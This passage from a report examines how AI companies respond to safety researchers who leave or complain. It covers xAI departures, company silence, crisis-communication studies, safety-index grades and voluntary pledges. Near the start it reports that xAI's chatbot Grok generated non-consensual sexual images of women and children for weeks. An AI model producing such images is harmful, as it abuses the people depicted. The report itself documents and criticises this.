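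Former employees gave The Verge another explanation. One said that many people had become disillusioned with the focus on sexual content in Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* in The Decoder. Both were anonymous, but Grok's recent history supports their accounts. It had generated sexual images of women and children without their consent for weeks before xAI stopped it.

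The departures may have had several causes. The Verge's report, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, noted that people often leave after a merger, and SpaceX had just merged with xAI. Neither Wu nor Ba had publicly blamed safety, so the former employees' complaints do not show why the two men left.

Musk did respond to the complaints about safety. According to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, he wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX make very safe cars and rockets without a large, independent safety department. This is an extreme version of OpenAI's argument for integrating safety staff with its researchers. His comparison leaves out that American regulators can order Tesla to recall a car and can refuse SpaceX permission to launch a rocket. No American agency had to approve a new version of Grok. If everyone at xAI is responsible for safety, it is unclear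 who can stop a release when colleagues disagree.

In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Fortune (2026) reported that nine of his eleven co-founders had left by then. Musk admitted more than most chief executives do, but he was writing about how he had built the company and did not mention safety.

A court may examine a related complaint. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in California, claiming it fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the lawsuit in June. A company can ignore a reporter, but it has to respond to a lawsuit, and Kim can ask the court to make xAI hand over relevant records. The two sides could still settle privately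 before anyone else sees those records.

### How long the silence lasted

In each of these cases, the company did not answer at least one news outlet, but the company or its chief executive commented elsewhere or later.

| Case | Who got no reply | What the company said elsewhere or later |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru, December 2020 | Platformer and NDTV | Dean's email to staff, which he put online |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Transformer | Comments to Business Insider and, about a month after the podcast, *The New York Times* |
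| Loss of OpenAI safety staff, August 2024 | Fortune, at first | A statement the next day |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Scripps News | A comment after her BBC interview |
| xAI's co-founders, February 2026 | CNN | Musk's posts on X |

OpenAI's delayed reply to Fortune in August 2024 was much the same as the one it had given Axios in June for *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), so the delay can't have been caused by having to write a new one. Someone may have missed the request, or the company may have decided to reply only after seeing the article.

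When a company keeps refusing to comment, it is usually refusing to answer a particular question. In its published comments, OpenAI discussed Aschenbrenner several times but did not address the formal warning he described. "Declined to comment" is stronger evidence of a refusal than "did not respond", because it means someone at the company received the question and chose not to answer.

### Reasons for saying little

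Employee privacy is a good reason not to discuss a dismissal. A company that publicly accuses a former employee of misconduct may harm their career and, if the accusation is false, face a defamation claim. This reason is weaker once the employee has described the grounds in public, as Aschenbrenner did. Privacy also does not prevent a company from discussing its policies. OpenAI could have told Hitzig how it would enforce its advertising principles without revealing anything about her.

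Litigation also gives companies a reason to be cautious. Once someone has sued or might sue, opposing lawyers can search every public statement for contradictions. A short denial is then the safest response, even for a company with strong evidence in its favour, so the brevity of a statement is a poor guide to who is right.

Security can justify withholding technical details, because confirming that a critic has found a real weakness helps the next attacker. But according to the *Times*, OpenAI's executives did not announce the 2023 breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They told staff at a meeting that April but did not inform the FBI, since they believed the hacker was a private individual. A company could disclose such a breach after fixing the weakness, and the theft of a dangerous technology would also affect people who are not its customers.

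A planned share offering can also affect what a company says. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, thought that xAI's losses might complicate SpaceX's offering. American securities law limits publicity that could increase demand for shares before investors have the official documents. During this "quiet period", companies can generally keep publishing ordinary factual information about their business. Forecasts carry more legal risk, and a promise about future safety spending is close to a forecast. Musk nevertheless kept posting about xAI, and Amodei published his September essay about ten weeks before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

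A company selling shares in the United States normally files an offering document called a Form S-1, which must describe the main risks to investors, including embarrassing ones. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in it, so the company has more reason to be accurate there than in a comment to a reporter.

However, the form covers what matters to investors, which may differ from what matters to the public. If half of a company's safety researchers leave but its sales keep growing, its lawyers might conclude that the general warning about keeping skilled employees, common in technology companies' filings, is enough. Readers would learn more if the company disclosed how many safety staff had left, or that their departure could delay a product. Leike's complaint about compute might never appear in a filing, because giving safety research less compute can leave more for products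 that earn money.

Companies may also fear that replying will draw attention to a critic, since a reply gives reporters a second story and turns a resignation letter into a dispute. Dean's detailed email did not calm the argument over Gebru, and more than 1,500 academic researchers protested, though they might well have done so anyway. Silence also has disadvantages. When xAI did not explain its departures to reporters, anonymous former employees supplied much of the explanation.

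### What research on crisis communication suggests

In his image repair theory, the communication scholar William Benoit sorted the ways people and organisations defend themselves into five groups. These groups fit AI companies' replies to safety staff quite well.

| Strategy | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Saying that it did not happen, or that someone else did it | OpenAI on why it dismissed Aschenbrenner |
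| Evading responsibility | Pleading ignorance, accident or good intentions | Altman saying he had not known about the equity provision |
| Reducing offensiveness | Making the act seem less bad, or recalling the company's virtues | OpenAI tying advertising to its mission |
| Corrective action | Repairing the damage or preventing a repeat | OpenAI releasing former staff from their promise not to criticise it |
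| Apology | Admitting fault and asking forgiveness | Altman's embarrassment over the exit papers |

One reply can combine several of these, as Altman's post about the exit papers did. The theory describes what a company is doing but is of limited use for predicting whether it will work.

W. Timothy Coombs, who also studies communication, tried to predict this with his situational crisis communication theory. He argued that a company should match its reply to how much people blame it. People assign little blame when the company is itself a victim, for example of a false rumour, and denial can then be enough. They assign more for an accident, when the company can explain that it did not intend the harm or could not control it. They assign the most when the company knowingly took a risk, and then it should apologise or compensate people. A history of similar crises increases the blame. Coombs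 also thought a company should tell people how to protect themselves before it attends to its reputation.

Under this theory, a company should offer something close to an apology if the public believes the complaint that it knowingly puts speed before safety. The companies mostly denied the complaint or reminded people of their good intentions, which makes sense if they think the complaint is false or expect few people to believe it.

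An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Patrick Vyncke tested whether companies should match their reply to their level of blame in *Restoring reputations in times of crisis* (2010). They assigned 316 consumers to nine versions of a company crisis, about 35 people to each. Each version combined one of Coombs's three levels of blame with one of three replies: denying the crisis, playing it down, or trying to make amends. The company's reputation suffered most when it could have prevented the crisis, as Coombs predicted. But making amends led to the best reputation overall, and matching the reply to the level of blame made no significant difference to reputation.

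*Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), by Donald Ferrin, Peter Kim and two colleagues, compared how far people trusted someone who apologised, denied an accusation, or would neither confirm nor deny it. Refusing to comment worked poorly whether the accusation concerned honesty or competence. When people suspected dishonesty, it left open the possibility of guilt, which an apology would have confirmed. When they suspected incompetence, it gave them no reason to expect improvement. An earlier experiment by the same four researchers found that denial repaired trust better than apology after an accusation of dishonesty, but that apology did better if evidence of guilt emerged later.

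These results probably apply only partly to AI companies. They suggest that silence hurts a company when people are paying attention, and that a denial is risky when a former employee may have documents. But participants in such experiments usually judge a stranger or a company within minutes, with nothing at stake. They also tend to read about harm that has already occurred, whereas many safety researchers warn about harm that may never happen. An AI company's own staff are especially unlike these participants because they may know how much compute a safety team received or what a colleague told the board. A well-chosen reply could reassure the public but make staff who know the facts angrier.

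## How have outside observers judged companies' safety promises?

Outside assessors mostly give AI companies middling to poor marks for safety, and the broadest assessment found that four leading developers had weakened earlier promises. Assessors can take a longer view than a reporter asking for comment after a resignation, comparing a company's promises with its conduct over months or years. But they still depend largely on what the company publishes and what former employees reveal.

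### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it treats staff who report problems. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute gathered company documents, research papers, news reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards rather than ranking the companies. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

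| Company | Overall grade and score | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 | No |
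| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 | No |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C since the previous edition, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. A B instead of a C from one reviewer in one area would have been about enough to keep the old grade. The gap between the top three companies and xAI is far too large to be explained by one reviewer's grade.

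The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits. This finding is more solid than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of each company's safety framework. OpenAI's new version lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because rivals could now point to the most cautious company's example. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting alternative.

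The Future of Life Institute also found that reassuring public statements by leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. For example, OpenAI opposed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety that Anthropic endorsed. Opposing a bill is weaker evidence of a broken promise, since a company can care about safety and still think the bill is badly written.

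Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The French company makes open models, which users can download and modify. Its objection is reasonable for some indicators. One is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have their own copy. But a company can publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers however it distributes its models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral many times but that it never answered the survey.

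The assessor, the Future of Life Institute, also has interests of its own. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and its listed projects include a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. A company could fairly object to losing marks for not signing its assessor's petition, although the reviewers seem to have given this little weight. Z.ai got a D in the area that includes this indicator, even though its chief executive was the only company leader to sign.

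The reviewers were volunteers, and the institute says it selected them partly for having no conflicts of interest. But some had taken sides on related questions. Stuart Russell, for instance, had endorsed the Right to Warn letter.

### How the institute scores whistleblowing

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. For one of them, the institute itself scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on points it adapted to AI from international standards. By then Anthropic had published a policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so OpenAI was no longer the only company with public whistleblowing rules. The table shows six of the points for the four companies with the best policies.

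| What the policy should provide | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| A separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
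| Anonymous messages in both directions between the employee and investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| News of the investigation within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year after the investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI scored 5 for protecting people who go to the media, which suggests some progress on the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter. In 2024, it had made no stated commitment on that request. Anthropic scored 0 for reports about executives, which fits a weakness one of its employees acknowledged in 2024, when reports about the company's safety policy went to a co-founder by default.

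Google's high scores are harder to interpret because it has not published its whistleblowing policy and earned many of its points by describing the policy in the survey. The institute says it cannot independently verify such claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A prospective employee can read OpenAI's terms before taking a job there but would have to trust the institute's summary of Google's.

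A score of 0 is also ambiguous, since the institute gives one whenever it has no information. Anthropic got a 0 for reporting back within three months. But SB 53 requires a developer to offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and to send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Anthropic would presumably have to send those updates even if its policy never mentioned them, so the 0 may reflect what the policy leaves out rather than what happens to an employee.

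Another indicator covers a company's record, including any retaliation against critics, its use of non-disparagement agreements, and departures linked to safety governance. The institute recommends that companies survey staff anonymously, with at least 70 percent agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey would include people who stay, whose views outsiders rarely hear. The evidence listed for the nine companies includes no such survey.

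The institute instead gives a patchy record. For OpenAI, it mentions Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal and the 2024 dispute over exit contracts. For Anthropic, it notes that nobody had publicly reported retaliation since mid-2025. Neither entry mentions the resignations of Zoë Hitzig or Mrinank Sharma, though *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had covered both more than three months before the institute's evidence cutoff. The institute may have left them out because Hitzig objected to advertising and Sharma named no specific failing. But its entry for Google includes a sales employee's retaliation claim that was unrelated to AI safety and that a judge had dismissed.

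Meta's record differed most from its written policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. After she published a memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote it or disparage the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Former OpenAI employees feared something similar in 2024, and her case suggests they had reason to worry about such clauses.

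The institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the reviewers had trouble judging what this meant. Some counted it slightly in the companies' favour, while others thought there was little to evaluate. A company would also have no reports if its employees were too afraid to complain.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using evidence up to the end of 2024. xAI was not one of the sixteen.

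The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. A company got a point only if its published documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled disagreements. They ignored news reports and leaks, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

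The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of them scored zero, and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

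Two of the questions relate to complaints by former OpenAI staff. One was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which usually deal with the misuse of products. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed this question but passed the other, on whether it advances AI safety research, although it had closed its Superalignment team that year.

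Both results make sense under the scoring rule. OpenAI published safety research, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when a company also acted to the contrary. A yes-or-no question can show whether a company does any safety research, but Leike's complaint was about how much OpenAI did.

The study also cannot show whether a company broke a promise or kept it without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, so a company might have kept the other seven privately. Secrecy about how model weights are protected may even be sensible, because a detailed description of the defences could help an attacker. But for every question about protecting weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much risk.

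Vague wording also made the promises harder to score. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because nobody had defined what it takes to "empower" a team or "protect" children. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report what they have done six months after making a promise. If Altman and Brockman had done this after their reply to Leike, readers could have compared the reply with a progress report by November 2024.

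### Promises made in Seoul

Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the month OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and set limits on acceptable risk. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those limits.

The promise to publish a framework is easy to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), citing an earlier count, reported that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. The Future of Life Institute, which grades seven of the signatories, found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Z.ai and Mistral had not. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed, so they had not made this promise.

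A company can change its framework after publishing it. In the institute's survey, Anthropic said it had substantially implemented its framework, which may well be true of the current version. But Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause four months earlier, and under the Seoul agreement companies were supposed to stop if they could not control the risk. The promise to stop is more important than the promise to publish a framework, but it is harder to test. Outsiders would have to know that a model had crossed a limit and that the safeguards had failed. In most cases the company would find out first and could decide whether to tell them.

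### The OpenAI Files and former employees

In June 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files*. They called it the most comprehensive collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, its culture and the integrity of its leaders, according to Fortune (2025). They did not grade OpenAI against its competitors, but they called for reforms as the company moved towards a more profit-driven structure.

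The collection makes it easier to find evidence scattered across court papers, articles and posts. But because it is a collection of concerns, its makers had little reason to include promises OpenAI kept, so it is a poor guide to how often the company keeps its word. They were also campaigning against the restructuring. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls OpenAI an "unaccountable Big Tech giant" and accuses Altman of repeatedly lying to board members. Oninvest reported that the two groups said they had received no money or editorial help from Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors, which removes one possible motive for bias but does not make them neutral.

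The announcement mentions hundreds of sources, but many sources can depend on the same few witnesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright all signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 and were among the twelve former employees who supported the court filing about OpenAI's nonprofit roots in April 2025. Kokotajlo was also the source for Fortune's count of departing safety staff, so anyone who treated the letter, the filing and the article as three separate groups of critics would count him three times.

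These witnesses are still worth hearing. Fortune reported that most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, so they had seen some of the decisions they described. One said that a fall in the value of OpenAI's equity could substantially affect his or her own finances, which makes that person's criticism more believable than criticism from someone who would profit from the company's troubles.

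Yet former employees who speak out are not a representative group. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, ten leave, and five of those say publicly that managers refused them compute. If their accounts agree and they have documents, they can establish that the refusals happened, but not how managers treated the other 95 researchers. Some of the 95 may have had all the compute they wanted, while others may have been refused it too and kept quiet to protect their jobs.

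### What legislators asked and required

Legislators can put critics' complaints directly to a company. After the 2024 departures, Senator Schatz and his colleagues asked OpenAI about compute for safety, and Senator Grassley raised its exit agreements. But a company doesn't have to open its records in response to a senator's letter. OpenAI answered the compute question with a broader promise and gave no figures.

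State laws can do more. According to the Future of Life Institute, SB 53 and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, protect certain employees who tell the authorities that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees do not have to show that the company broke a law, which addresses one complaint in the Right to Warn letter. These protections would not have covered everyone who left. Hitzig's warning about advertising, for example, did not describe the kind of catastrophic risk these laws address.

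The Illinois law also requires independent audits. If auditors can inspect internal records, they could tell whether a company is keeping a safeguard secret or doesn't have one. The institute and Wang and colleagues could not determine this from public documents. The institute's reviewers warned that such rules will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously.

### What general grades say about a particular reply

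Neither the institute nor Wang and colleagues scored the statements that companies make after a resignation, but their results provide some background. Four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause, so readers have good reason to ask what would stop a company from weakening its next promise too.

But a company's general record is a poor guide to how well it answers a particular resignation. OpenAI came first in the White House study, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, even though its leaders had answered Leike that May without mentioning compute. Conversely, a company with an F could give a departing researcher a precise and honest answer. The institute's July grades also predate Coxon's resignation and the promises that Amodei and Altman made afterwards.

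A systematic study of these replies could borrow much of the White House method. Researchers would first list the departures, including the quiet ones, so that famous disputes did not dominate the results. Two people would then score each reply separately and check each promise on a fixed date, perhaps a year later. They would probably disagree fairly often about whether a company had "partly answered" a complaint, since two careful scorers often disagreed over commitments that were already in writing.

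It would be harder to tell whether a resignation caused a change. A study that counted every change after a resignation as its effect would attribute Anthropic's new scaling policy to Sharma's resignation, although the company had probably begun work on the policy before he left. To avoid this error, researchers would need to know what the company was planning before the person resigned, and those plans are usually in internal documents.
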